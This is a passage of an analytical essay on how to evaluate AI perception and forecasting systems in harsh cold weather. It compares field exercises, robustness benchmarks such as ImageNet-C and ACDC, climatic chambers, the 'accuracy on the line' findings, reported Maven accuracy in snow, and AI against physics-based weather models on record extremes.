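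The 9% is approximate because the formula is for the precision of an average, and the exact bound for a record with no failures depends on how failures cluster. If they all fall on occasional bad days, when the system fails a little more than a third of the time, the bound is between 9 and 10%. If failure rates vary more smoothly from day to day (following a beta distribution, a common choice for rates), it is about 4.5%. The first pattern is more plausible in harsh weather, since storms come and go. There are no published daily results from which to estimate r for the exercises described so far, so an evaluator would have to guess r or collect the data.

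### The worst weather leaves the least data

Counting days assumes that each day contributes something. In JPMRC 26-02, the US Army's brigade exercise in Alaska in February 2026, the harshest ones contributed almost nothing. Moerbe matches each day's weather with its main events:

| February | Weather | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Clear, visibility 10 miles, wind chill −26 °F (−32 °C) | Exercise begins; first air assault |
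| 14 | Visibility below half a mile | Weather hampers drones and helicopters |
| 15 | Visibility down to a quarter of a mile | Enemy overruns an artillery battery; suspected friendly fire |
| 16 | Mostly clear, wind chill −25 °F | Heaviest enemy losses |
| 17 | Wind chill −27 °F, 21 inches of snow | Major attacks stall |
| 18 | Heavy snow, 25 inches deep, visibility often below a mile | Engineers open a route; enemy rockets hit a cavalry troop |
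| 19 | Blizzard, gusts to 40 mph, 26 inches of snow | Play pauses; mid-exercise review |
| 20 | Extreme cold | All units shelter in place |
| 21 | Low cloud | Weather forces a change to an air assault under way |
| 22 | Cold, clearing | Brigade goes over to the defence |
| 23 | Blowing snow, poor visibility | Final battle; weather limits movement and flying |

The blizzard stopped the exercise on the 19th, and the cold kept everyone under shelter on the 20th. The exercise therefore included almost no trials in a blizzard. With zero trials, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁰ = 1 for any failure rate p, so the exercise can't rule out even a 100% failure rate in those conditions.

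Bad weather short of a blizzard also left gaps. Observers reported that high winds and poor visibility kept drones from collecting anything, and Moerbe thinks that scouts and other ground-based sources supplied much, perhaps most, of the brigade's reconnaissance. A detector that works on drone images would therefore have received a disproportionate share of them on clear, bitterly cold days like the 13th and the 16th, and few showing driving snow. Yet the suspected friendly-fire incident came on the 15th, when visibility was down to a quarter of a mile, and software meant to help gunners tell friend from enemy would have to work in those conditions.

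This can badly distort an average. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ten-day exercise has five clear days, three murky ones and two days of storm, and that the detector misses 4%, 20% and 60% of vehicles in these respective conditions. Drones photograph 50 vehicles on each clear day, 15 on each murky day and none in the storm. The evaluator then has 295 vehicles to score, of which the detector can be expected to miss 19, a measured miss rate of 6.4%. If the brigade needs to find vehicles equally often on all ten days, the rate that matters to it is 0.5 × 4% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. The measured rate is about a third of that, even though every photographed vehicle was scored correctly.

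People still have to make decisions when bad weather grounds drones. Snow cut off a support area in the exercise for 36 hours, and someone had to decide which units could wait for fuel and which casualties could be moved. A supply forecast or a route planner would have been most useful then. An image detector is less needed when no drone can fly, although imagery from other sources may still arrive. In wartime, an enemy might also keep operating in conditions where a safety rule would pause an exercise.

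The exercise staff did gather more data on the brigade than in any earlier year, from sensors, observers and the soldiers' own reviews. Records like these could help establish ground truth for scoring a model.

### Is finding faults enough?

Supporters of exercises can reasonably reply that this arithmetic concerns rates, while they are looking for faults. If the software once places a vehicle in the wrong valley, it can do so again, and learning that doesn't require 59 trials, a threshold or a second staff. Soldiers discovered Maven's flickering marks and its trouble with changing weather by using the system. The Pentagon's manual also has a place for this kind of evidence, since it tells testers to document unexpected outcomes.

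The reply that exercises are meant to find faults justifies holding them, but it does much less to support the conclusions people draw from them. An officer who calls a drill a great success is claiming that the system works well, and the drill's purpose doesn't support that claim. If the drill found no faults, the zero-failure bound still limits what he can claim, and if it found several, he needs to explain them.

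Fault-finding also depends on ground truth more than its defenders admit. The last section's hypothetical fault appeared once in every 500 hours, and a hundred people using the system for 20 hours each had a 98% chance of encountering it. If the fault is silent and users notice it only one time in 20, the chance that anybody reports it drops to 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. An independent record of where the vehicles were would restore most of the lost chance of detection.

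Clustering also makes weather-dependent faults harder to find. If a fault appears only in weather that occurs on one February day in 20, and we treat the days as independent, a ten-day exercise has a 40% chance of meeting that weather, however many people take part. If the weather is bad enough to halt the exercise, the chance of finding the fault is lower still.

A fault only has to occur once to be discovered, but confirming that engineers have fixed it takes more than one success. After Maven's developers improved an algorithm for a wider range of weather, for example, measuring how often it still failed in that weather would take many scored trials in the same conditions. An exercise can't guarantee those trials because its organizers can't control the weather.

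Neither an operational test nor an exercise can produce severe weather on demand. A ten-day test in Alaska samples no more days than a ten-day exercise, observations within each day are just as correlated, and safety officers would stop either one in a blizzard. But testers know what to score, have a record to score it against, and can state plainly that they have no data from blizzards. To fill such gaps, the Department of Defense manual calls for simulating infrequent and dangerous conditions, and it requires testers to check how faithfully the simulation represents both the system and its environment.

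## The case for benchmarks and climatic chambers

People who favour benchmarks and climatic chambers would start with controlled tests, rather than use them only to fill gaps in field tests, because the tester can choose the conditions. If a detector finds a truck in an image but misses it after software adds snow, the snow caused the miss, since nothing else changed. Testers can run a rival detector on the same altered image, and a computer can repeat the comparison thousands of times before anyone relies on either detector in the mountains.

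An exercise can't test two systems in identical conditions. If a brigade tries one detector this February and another next February, it can't tell how much of any difference in results comes from the weather. Comparing scores from separate datasets, such as the Nordic drone footage and a dataset without extreme weather, has the same weakness.

### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned the idea into a standard test for image classifiers, programs that name the main object in a picture. They used software to corrupt the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 15 ways. Four of these corruptions imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness). The others imitate electronic noise, blur and digital faults such as heavy compression.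 Each corruption has five severities, so the benchmark, ImageNet-C, contains 75 corrupted versions of the image set. A photograph of a frog still shows a frog after synthetic snow is added, so the original labels can serve as ground truth.

Developers may train on other images, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions because a network trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning, including one that imitates rain or mud on a lens.

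Raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions, since fog usually hides more than a change in brightness does. The benchmark therefore divides a system's errors by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the percentage of images that a system gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, then

corruption error = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the system / [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for AlexNet

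With invented numbers for snow:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system, % wrong | 35 | 46 | 58 | 68 | 78 | 285 |
| Baseline, % wrong | 62 | 73 | 81 | 88 | 93 | 397 |

The corruption error is 285 / 397 = 72%, so the new system makes 72% as many mistakes as the baseline in snow. The mean corruption error is the average of this figure over all 15 corruptions.

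The new system may be more accurate on all images, including clean ones. To separate resistance to snow from general accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtract each system's error on clean images before dividing. Suppose the new system gets 24% of clean images wrong and the baseline 43%. The relative error is then (285 − 5 × 24) / (397 − 5 × 43) = 165 / 182, or 91%, which means that snow lowers the new system's accuracy almost as much as the baseline's.

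Something similar had happened across the field. ResNet-50, a much later network than AlexNet, had a lower mean corruption error, at 76.7%, but its relative score was 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Newer networks were more accurate but hardly more robust, which nobody could have established without giving old and new networks the same test.

Those scores are now out of date. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) notes that starting from models trained on very large datasets can make image recognition substantially more robust. Researchers have also made harder tests. In *Later Is Better* (2026), two small models got 47–51% of images right on one successor to ImageNet-C and 41–43% on another, at the highest severity. Both models had been reduced to save computation, so larger ones may do much better.

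The mean corruption error is a poor guide for an Arctic unit, because snow makes up only a fifteenth of it, the same share as image compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world, and equal weights are a rough substitute for that. The separate scores for snow, frost and fog are more useful to a buyer in Alaska. Critics quoted in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) add that ImageNet-C often underestimates robustness, because the system has no information about a corruption in advance, even when it meets the same one repeatedly. A camera in a snowstorm records much the same snow in every frame, and some software can adapt to it.

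### Recording real bad weather

Synthetic snow depends on the program that draws it, so other researchers record real weather. This gives them less control, because real weather "cannot be dialled in" (*FogDrive*, 2026). For *ACDC* (2021), Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool recovered part of that control by driving around Switzerland for several days in fog, rain, snow or darkness, then repeating the routes on clear days. They chose 4,006 images taken in these harsh conditions, split almost equally among the four.

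The task is to assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or person. Annotators needed 3.3 hours per image on average. Where they couldn't make something out, they consulted the video and the clear-weather picture of the same place. This reduces the problem of hidden objects seen in the Nordic dataset, although it works better for walls than for parked cars, which may have left before the second drive.

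ACDC scores use intersection over union. For each class, the number of pixels that both the prediction and the ground truth assign to that class is divided by the number that either one assigns to it. If a car covers 100 pixels and the software marks 100 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly, the score is 80 / 120, or 67%. The final score is the average across classes.

Scores vary greatly with the data a model may learn from. A model that Sakaridis and colleagues trained only on clear-weather streets scored 38.0%. Under the same rule, *Semantic Prism* (2026) lists several models at 46–50%, and *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) gives 56.7% for a larger one. If a model may also study ACDC's training images without their labels, the best claimed result is 73.0%, in *Ultra* (2026). Five months earlier, *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation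 under Adverse Conditions* (2026) claimed a tenth of a point less, a difference that could easily be luck in training. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), which repeated each experiment ten times to guard against such luck, reports 78.3% on the validation images for a model trained on labelled pictures from every kind of weather.

A unit that will never have labelled pictures of its own valley should therefore expect results nearer the lower figures, and weaker ones at night. The larger model in the adaptation survey scored 69.2% in fog, 59.8% in rain, 57.5% in snow and only 40.3% at night. Night was also the weakest condition for the models in *LiDSeg* (2026), at 54.9–56.0%, even though they had been trained on ACDC. This is useful to know before an Arctic winter, and a unit wouldn't learn it from an exercise report that recorded only that the software "worked".

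In *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset*, Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues (2020) concentrated on snow. Their car carried eight cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, on 75 short drives around Waterloo, Ontario. They graded snowfall as light, medium, heavy or extreme by counting the laser returns from flakes near the car, and published 7,000 labelled frames.

All 75 drives took place on three days, however, so the dataset has the same weakness as short exercises. If results from the same day have a correlation of 0.3 (again an invented figure), three days can't give an effective sample size above 3 / 0.3 = 10, however many frames the car records. Snowfall varied within the dataset, but a detector's score on these drives is weak evidence of how it would perform on a fourth day with different light or wetter snow.

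*Boreas* (Burnett, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) covers far more days. The team drove mostly the same Toronto route for a year, covering about 350 km, some of it in falling snow, and recorded the car's position to within centimetres for most of that distance. Snowflakes clutter the lidar scans but hardly change the radar images. The 326,180 labelled boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians all come from sunny weather, so the dataset can be used to test how well a system locates its own car in a snowstorm, but not whether it detects other cars there.

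Its successor, *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026), extended the work to nine routes and 643 km, with snow banks, a snowstorm and featureless farmland. On some farm roads the team followed another car closely so that it would raise dust. Road tests allow little more control over conditions than this. Many leading methods for tracking a vehicle's position did much worse on the harder routes, and Lisus and colleagues conclude that these methods had overfitted to easy roads.

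Their ground truth relies on satellite signals, which tunnels block and tall buildings disturb. On the city-centre route, recorded positions for the same spot differ by up to 80 cm between drives, so the team leaves that route out of its localization results. A tester who wants to measure the effects of losing satellite navigation needs another way to know where the vehicle was.

Real recordings can also mislead people about causes. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) ran five lidar detectors on the Canadian data and on a snowier set from northern Michigan. The detectors found cars more reliably as the snowfall grew heavier. Filtering the flakes out of the Michigan scans raised the scores by an average of 6.7%, which showed that falling snow did harm detection, but the upward trend remained. The cars in heavy snow had returned more laser points, which made them easier to detect,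 so anyone who sorted the results by weather alone would have concluded that snow helps. Yang and Bos suspect that settled snow enlarges a car and scatters more light back to the sensor, though they haven't confirmed it.

### Iced lenses and missing images

All of these recordings except the Nordic footage come from cars on roads. The car recordings do not include views such as a snow-filled valley from a drone or a glacier from a ridge. They also tend to omit the weather's effects on the sensor.

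*Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) reports that snow and ice on a lens can temporarily blind a camera. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) describes scarce data as a common obstacle to work on obstructed cameras, though *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) lists a collection of footage from public-safety vehicles on patrol that includes iced glass and dirty windscreens. The ACDC team kept its camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, which protected the lens and probably improved the pictures. ImageNet-C covers a fault that the team avoided, using synthetic frost that imitates ice crystals on a lens or window.

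Dataset builders also tend to leave out recordings with missing inputs. Pitropov and colleagues excluded one Canadian drive from their labelled set because it lacked 15 images from a camera. That was sensible for a tidy dataset, but a system in the field has to cope with such gaps. Lisus and colleagues handled a similar fault more usefully. A software bug had interrupted their motion sensor for up to 0.4 seconds at a time, and they published both the record with gaps and a repaired copy so that others can test on either. They did, however, delete the readings of a worn-out lidar beam.

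A tester can also damage the input data on purpose. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, released a toolkit with 94 routines that damage recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The faults come from hardware, the environment, calibration, software or a combination of causes. Each has four severities and can appear in bursts, and the toolkit labels every damaged frame with the fault's category and severity. A developer can use it to find out whether a detector fails gradually or suddenly, and whether it gives any warning. The paper shows what the damage looks like on Boreas data but doesn't measure how much it reduces any detector's performance.

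### Climatic chambers and cold-region trials

Software can add frost to an image, but it can't reproduce the physical effects of cold on hardware, such as a drained battery or a cracked screen. Climatic chambers give hardware testers the same control over conditions that ImageNet-C gives image researchers. Researchers sometimes combine the two methods. *LiSnowNet* (2022) describes a lidar dataset that another team recorded in a chamber, with simulated rain and fog in front of a vehicle. Each laser point has a label showing whether the weather caused it.

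MIL-STD-810, the US military's standard for environmental testing, has separate methods for low temperature and for the low air pressure found at altitude. The cold method distinguishes storage from operation, because a tablet that survives a night in a freezing truck may still shut down when someone uses it. A pass shows that the hardware kept running, but not that the software on it gave the right answers.

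In July 2024, an Army medical team tested its new arctic shelters at the McKinley Climatic Laboratory, on an Air Force base in Florida. Parish (2024) reports in *Army tests arctic shelter program in Air Force climate lab* that the five-day test included temperatures down to −60 °F (−51 °C) and winds up to 80 mph. The two extremes may not have coincided, since a photo caption describes 80 mph winds at −20 °F. The team looked for leaks and cold spots, and checked that warmth from the shelters wouldn't melt frozen ground and leave puddles inside.

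Jack Philpott, an assistant programme manager, said that only this laboratory could hold four new kits and an older "control" shelter at once under identical conditions. Most exercises lack such a control. If a new shelter loses heat faster than the old one beside it, the weather can't be the reason. Philpott also argued that the battlefield is the wrong place to discover that equipment can't stand the cold, and that early tests avoid expensive repairs later. Parish doesn't report how the shelters performed, and the test didn't involve decision-support software. A similar test of such software could show whether the processor slows down or the battery dies before the detector finishes processing its images.

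Cold-region trials offer less control but involve real terrain and real users. In March 2021 the US Army's test command tested the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset that gives soldiers shared information about their surroundings, in Alaska. *Combat Advantage in the Cold* (Bacon, 2021) describes soldiers from an Alaska brigade using it at temperatures as low as −30 °F (−34 °C). The testers set tasks, including land navigation and quickly finding targets, and picked observation points for a reconnaissance scenario in steep, complex terrain. One soldier pointed out that falling into five feet of snow also tests how software and hardware work together when jarred.

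This was much closer to an operational test than to an exercise, because the test command chose the tasks to learn about the headset. The headset's project manager, Colonel Troy Denomy, accepted that testers need the independence "to call balls and strikes". Bacon describes how the Army set up the trial but gives no navigation errors, target times or failure counts, so the public account doesn't show how well the headset performed.

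The Army's cold-weather testers also use less controlled conditions once the controlled work is done. The Arctic Regions Test Center specializes in developmental tests, which help engineers improve a design before the Army fields it. *U.S. Army Arctic Regions Test Center personnel support major joint expedition* (Schauer, 2025) describes how the center's staff put a new all-terrain vehicle through punishing trials, then took two of the vehicles on an expedition of nearly 500 miles over tundra and sea ice in northern Canada as a further test. Because the vehicle had already been through the trials, a breakdown on the ice would more likely have pointed to something the trials couldn't reproduce.

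### One stress at a time

Supporters of exercises object that controlled tests usually apply stresses one at a time and without users. ACDC, for example, allows only one type of adverse condition per recording, so it has no images of snow at night.

The omission can matter a great deal. Suppose a detector finds 90% of vehicles on a clear day, 80% in snow by day and 70% on a clear night (invented figures). If the two losses added up, it would find 60% on a snowy night. But *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings* notes that light scattered back into the camera can obscure the picture, especially at night. A lamp that helps on a clear night may therefore light up falling snow and hide the vehicles behind it. If the detector finds only 30% on a snowy night, the extra loss of 30 points is an interaction between snow and darkness.

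The standard reply is a factorial design, in which the tester runs every combination of the chosen stresses. Three stresses, each present or absent, need eight runs. Snow is present in four of them, so the difference between the average results with and without snow estimates its effect. The same eight runs also provide estimates for the other two stresses. A tester who applied one stress at a time would need 16 runs for equal precision (four with no stress and four with each stress alone) and would not learn how the stresses interact.

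Some recent datasets partly cover combinations of harsh conditions. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) has 25 scenarios, made up of four kinds of route in each of six conditions and one more scenario in good light. It treats fog, rain and snow as separate conditions from bright, dim and dark, so it has no category for snow in the dark. *SnowyLane* (2025) combines three levels of snow cover with computed snowfall of about 5 to 20 mm an hour. *BTSeg* (2023) describes a small benchmark of real photographs that includes rain at night, and *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) includes synthetic snow at night.

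The number of runs is hardly an obstacle when testing on recorded data. The 94 faults in Possenti and colleagues' toolkit form 4,371 pairs, or about 70,000 combinations with four severities for each fault. Many of these may make no physical sense, but a computer could run the rest without exposing anyone to the cold. Possenti and colleagues say that earlier tools covered compound faults only marginally.

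Simulation produces only the interactions that somebody has programmed, though. Yang and Bos note that simulated snow is mostly airborne and leaves out the snow that settles on objects, which may have mattered more in their data than the falling flakes. A factorial test using such snow would measure the effects of airborne snow precisely but miss those of settled snow. Supporters also need to establish whether any of these scores predict performance in the field.

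They are also less informative about decisions. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes that most research on bad weather treats it as a sensing problem and has largely left unexplored how it affects reasoning and decision-making. A benchmark can count the vehicles that a detector missed in the snow, but an officer's decision to send a patrol depends on more than that.

Testers can also bring people into a climatic chamber. The main chamber at McKinley is about 77 by 79 metres, large enough for a command post. A staff could spend a night there at −40°, in gloves, working through recorded images whose correct answers the testers already know. They wouldn't face an enemy or a blocked road, but the testers could repeat the night at the same temperature with another staff and a different detector.

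## Do benchmark scores predict performance in snow and record weather?

A controlled test is useful to a unit in the field only if its scores carry over to the field. Buyers use scores to choose between systems and to estimate how often the chosen one will be right, and a benchmark can help them choose well without giving an accurate estimate. If snow lowers every detector's score by 30 points, the best detector indoors is still the best outdoors, but a commander who expects its indoor score will overestimate its performance by 30 points.

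### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence that scores carry over comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on held-out images of the kind it had learned from and on images from a different source. They plotted each model's accuracy on the unfamiliar images against its accuracy on the familiar ones.

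For many shifts, plotting models' accuracy on the original test data against their accuracy on the shifted data gave a nearly straight line. This was not guaranteed, because two models can reach the same accuracy by relying on different features, and a shift could harm one much more than the other. With synthetic fog on small photographs, R² (the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for) was 0.990 across 790 models. With satellite images taken years after the training images, and each model scored on the region where it was least accurate, R² was 0.984 across 162 models. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved its result along the line rather than off it.

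The lines are straightest after a stretch of both axes. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them, so equal steps in percentage points are not equal steps in quality. Miller and colleagues therefore replace each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction a of the area to its left. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy in new conditions) ≈ c + m · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar images)

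where m and c depend on the shift. Two invented shifts, both with m = 0.7, show how much c matters:

| Familiar images | Mild shift (c = 0) | Severe shift (c = −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 42% |
| 90% | 82% | 54% |
| 95% | 88% | 64% |

The three detectors rank in the same order in every column, so a buyer can use the benchmark to choose the best one. But the buyer can't tell from the benchmark whether the 90% detector will be right 82% or 54% of the time in new conditions. Finding out requires a field test of a few models on labelled images from those conditions. The test can be fairly small, because a few models can be enough to fit the line that predicts the others' accuracy from their benchmark scores.

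*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate the line without labels, using the share of images on which two networks give the same answer. When accuracies fall on a line, these agreement rates tend to fall on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement in a new valley requires only unlabeled pictures of the valley. The method depends on the accuracies falling on a line, which is hard to check without labels.

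Even the ranking is less reliable than an R² of 0.99 suggests. That R² is calculated across models from very poor to very good, whereas a buyer usually compares a few of the best. If two detectors score 94% and 95% on the benchmark, a scatter of a point or two around the fitted line can reverse their order in the field.

Miller and colleagues also offer a simplified theory of why the lines appear. In it, two classes of image are two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. With so many dimensions, that direction almost never lines up with the one a classifier uses to separate the clouds, so the move has little effect on accuracy. Simple classifiers then lie close to a line with slope m = α/γ.

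The theory suggests that the line can break if a shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. Adding plain random noise to every pixel does this, and R² fell to 0.44. When the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs, R² was 0.93. This matters for night work because dim light makes camera images noisy. The line can also break if someone who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift, which is roughly what an enemy does when he paints his vehicles to defeat a particular detector.

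Scores on familiar data sometimes predict performance on new data very poorly. In one medical dataset, models were trained to find tumours in tissue samples from some hospitals, then tested on samples from another hospital that stained and imaged its slides differently. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from the new one. Wildlife cameras are a closer analogy to a drone over an unfamiliar valley, because each camera has its own angle, light and background. The R² between scores on familiar cameras and scores on new ones was 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet, but only 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

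A later paper, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), shows that models that score higher on familiar data can score lower on shifted data. Wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this. Snow scenes are a likely place for it, since people who label them will sometimes confuse snowdrifts with cars.

### Maven's accuracy in snow

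The public figures for Maven measure how often it was right and don't compare its algorithms. Bloomberg published the best-known figures in 2024. According to the Kyiv Independent's account of them, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. These figures are now out of date, because developers have had more than two years to retrain the algorithms. They also don't include a separate score for soldiers in snow. If snow makes tanks harder for people to recognise too, the gap between 84% and 30% overstates the software's disadvantage.

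Newer reporting adds a second example but no newer figure for snow. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a magazine review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, describes models whose success rate was 70% in Afghanistan, where people stood out against dusty ground, and 30% in the Philippines, where there was thick jungle. A planner relying on the Afghan score would have expected more than twice the success the models had in the Philippines. Combat also changes how targets look, and in Ukraine the algorithms struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

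Success rates also leave out false alarms. According to the review, Maven was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre long after it went into use in Ukraine. At that rate, the 7,200 square kilometres that software searched in one Scarlet Dragon round would produce 72,000 false detections. If there were one real tank in every ten square kilometres (an invented density) and the software found 60% of them, it would make 0.06 correct detections per square kilometre against ten false ones, so about one detection in 170 would be a tank.

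The armed forces may still reasonably prefer such software to nothing. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, so a thousand analysts would need a month. Soldiers who are right 84% of the time on the pictures they look at will still miss anything in the pictures they have no time to view.

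All of this evidence is second-hand, and nobody has published the test images or scoring rules behind it. A reviewer in Lawfare suggests readers might wonder whether Manson sometimes received a curated view of the programme. That concern applies more to the successes than to the 30% figures, which a programme office would have little reason to exaggerate.

### Weather models and broken records

Weather forecasting offers far better data, because every forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days. It also has two kinds of system that do the same job. Physics-based models use equations of motion and heat to compute how the atmosphere will change. Learned models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather, and they now match or beat physics-based models on many standard benchmarks.

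In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether that success extends to weather more extreme than anything in the training data. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, to find the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records, including 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone. Three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) and HRES, the main physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF, had forecast that weather up to ten days ahead.

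Across all days, the learned models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly every lead time, and all but Pangu-Weather had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. But in record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest in the first few days of the forecast. An army that chose its forecasts by average score would therefore have chosen models that were less accurate than HRES in record weather.

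The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They predicted heat records too cool and cold records too warm, as if each place had a soft limit that forecasts rarely passed. HRES's error on cold records barely changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues attribute the learned models' errors to the fact that a network fitted to 39 years of weather essentially interpolates between patterns in those years, and the networks they tested contain no law of physics that would push a forecast beyond them. Sebastian Engelke, one of the team, told Carbon Brief that such models are "relatively constrained to the range of this dataset". The equations in HRES, like the heat-transfer laws in CoWEDA, hold just as well at temperatures never before recorded at a location.

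Other researchers, and one of the original team, later found a problem with the scoring behind this result. It covered only the days on which a record fell, which creates what statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicts a record every day will score well, because the scoring leaves out false alarms on all other days.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares measures on a single set of forecasts for 2022. A made-up example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a valley's record low for February is −40 °C. One model forecasts −38 °C and misses a record when the temperature drops to −42 °C. Another forecasts −42 °C, but the temperature drops only to −38 °C, so the forecast is a false alarm. Both are wrong by 4 °C. Squared error on record days gives the miss 16 penalty points and leaves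 out the false alarm, because no record was set that day. A threshold-weighted version scores every day but counts only the part of the error beyond the record. It gives the miss 4 points and the false alarm 12.

HRES generally won under the first measure. Under the second it did considerably worse than all three learned models at longer ranges. The counts explain why:

| Model | Heat: missed / false | Cold: missed / false | Wind: missed / false |
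|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% / 65% | 49% / 46% | 62% / 62% |
| Aurora (learned) | 73% / 29% | 65% / 22% | 90% / 36% |
| GraphCast (learned) | 70% / 50% | 70% / 37% | 91% / 68% |
| Pangu-Weather (learned) | 82% / 50% | 94% / 43% | 96% / 76% |

"Missed" is the share of actual records that a model failed to forecast, and "false" is the share of its forecast records that never happened. Both combine forecasts from one to ten days ahead. For every 100 cold records, HRES caught about 51 and raised about 43 false alarms, while Aurora caught about 35 and raised about 10. HRES therefore catches 16 more records but raises 33 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than about twice as much harm as a false alarm. Neither squared-error measure takes that difference in harm into account. For a patrol leader, a miss may well be that much worse, since he loses a day to a false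 alarm but his soldiers could lose their fingers after a miss.

The reversal in the table is limited, because the learned models ranked in roughly the same order on records as on ordinary weather. Pangu-Weather, for example, was generally the weakest model on ordinary weather and also missed the most records of every kind. The exception to this order was HRES, the physics-based model, which had not been fitted to data in the same way. Miller and colleagues had compared only models trained on examples, so their results gave no reason to expect HRES to follow the same pattern.

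The soft limit could also arise without any failure to extrapolate. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the valley will drop to −45 °C, a record, and otherwise it will stay at −35 °C. Developers usually train single-answer models to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does so is the average, −37 °C, which hides the one-in-five risk of a record. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will show something like −45 °C or −35 °C and will sometimes correctly forecast the record.

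Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* by comparing ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two learned ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based one on heat over land in 2022. Their main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. For record heat three days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 24% and 21% better than the physics-based one. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the learned ones.

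A standard statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's share to 9–16%, as low as the learned models', but the ensemble's Brier scores were still worse. Some of the learned models' lead therefore came from a bias that weather services already know how to reduce.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. It first recalibrates single-answer forecasts against the observed weather, then measures how much information they contain. GraphCast and FuXi performed best in most settings, and the models' ranking hardly changed between moderate extremes and records. This supports the idea that rankings carry over to record weather if the forecasts can be recalibrated, which requires local observations.

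Zhang and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. They also scored the cases in which the forecast, rather than the weather, broke the record, and they compared how many records each model caught at a given rate of false alarms. HRES did better in both comparisons. In a press release from Zhang's university, KIT (2026), Engelke maintains that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable". Given the ensemble results, that claim is too broad for heat. Wessel and colleagues concede that learned models may still extrapolate badly, but in 2022 the learned models' heat forecasts were no worse than those of the physics-based models.

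#### Storms beyond the training data

Storms are a harder case because few exceed everything in a 39-year record. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which learned models tracked tropical cyclones more accurately than physics-based models but underestimated the strongest cyclones. Results for individual events are mixed. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues note that learned models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on that summer's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. GraphCast also predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, possibly because it had learned from similar storms in other regions.

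Wessel and colleagues recommend a more direct experiment, in which researchers remove the extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and check whether it can still forecast them. Both versions of the model are tested on the same storms, so the comparison separates the model's ability to extrapolate from the effect of the choice of score. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether learned models can forecast cyclones or rainfall more extreme than any on record.

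### Avalanche forecasts beside human forecasters

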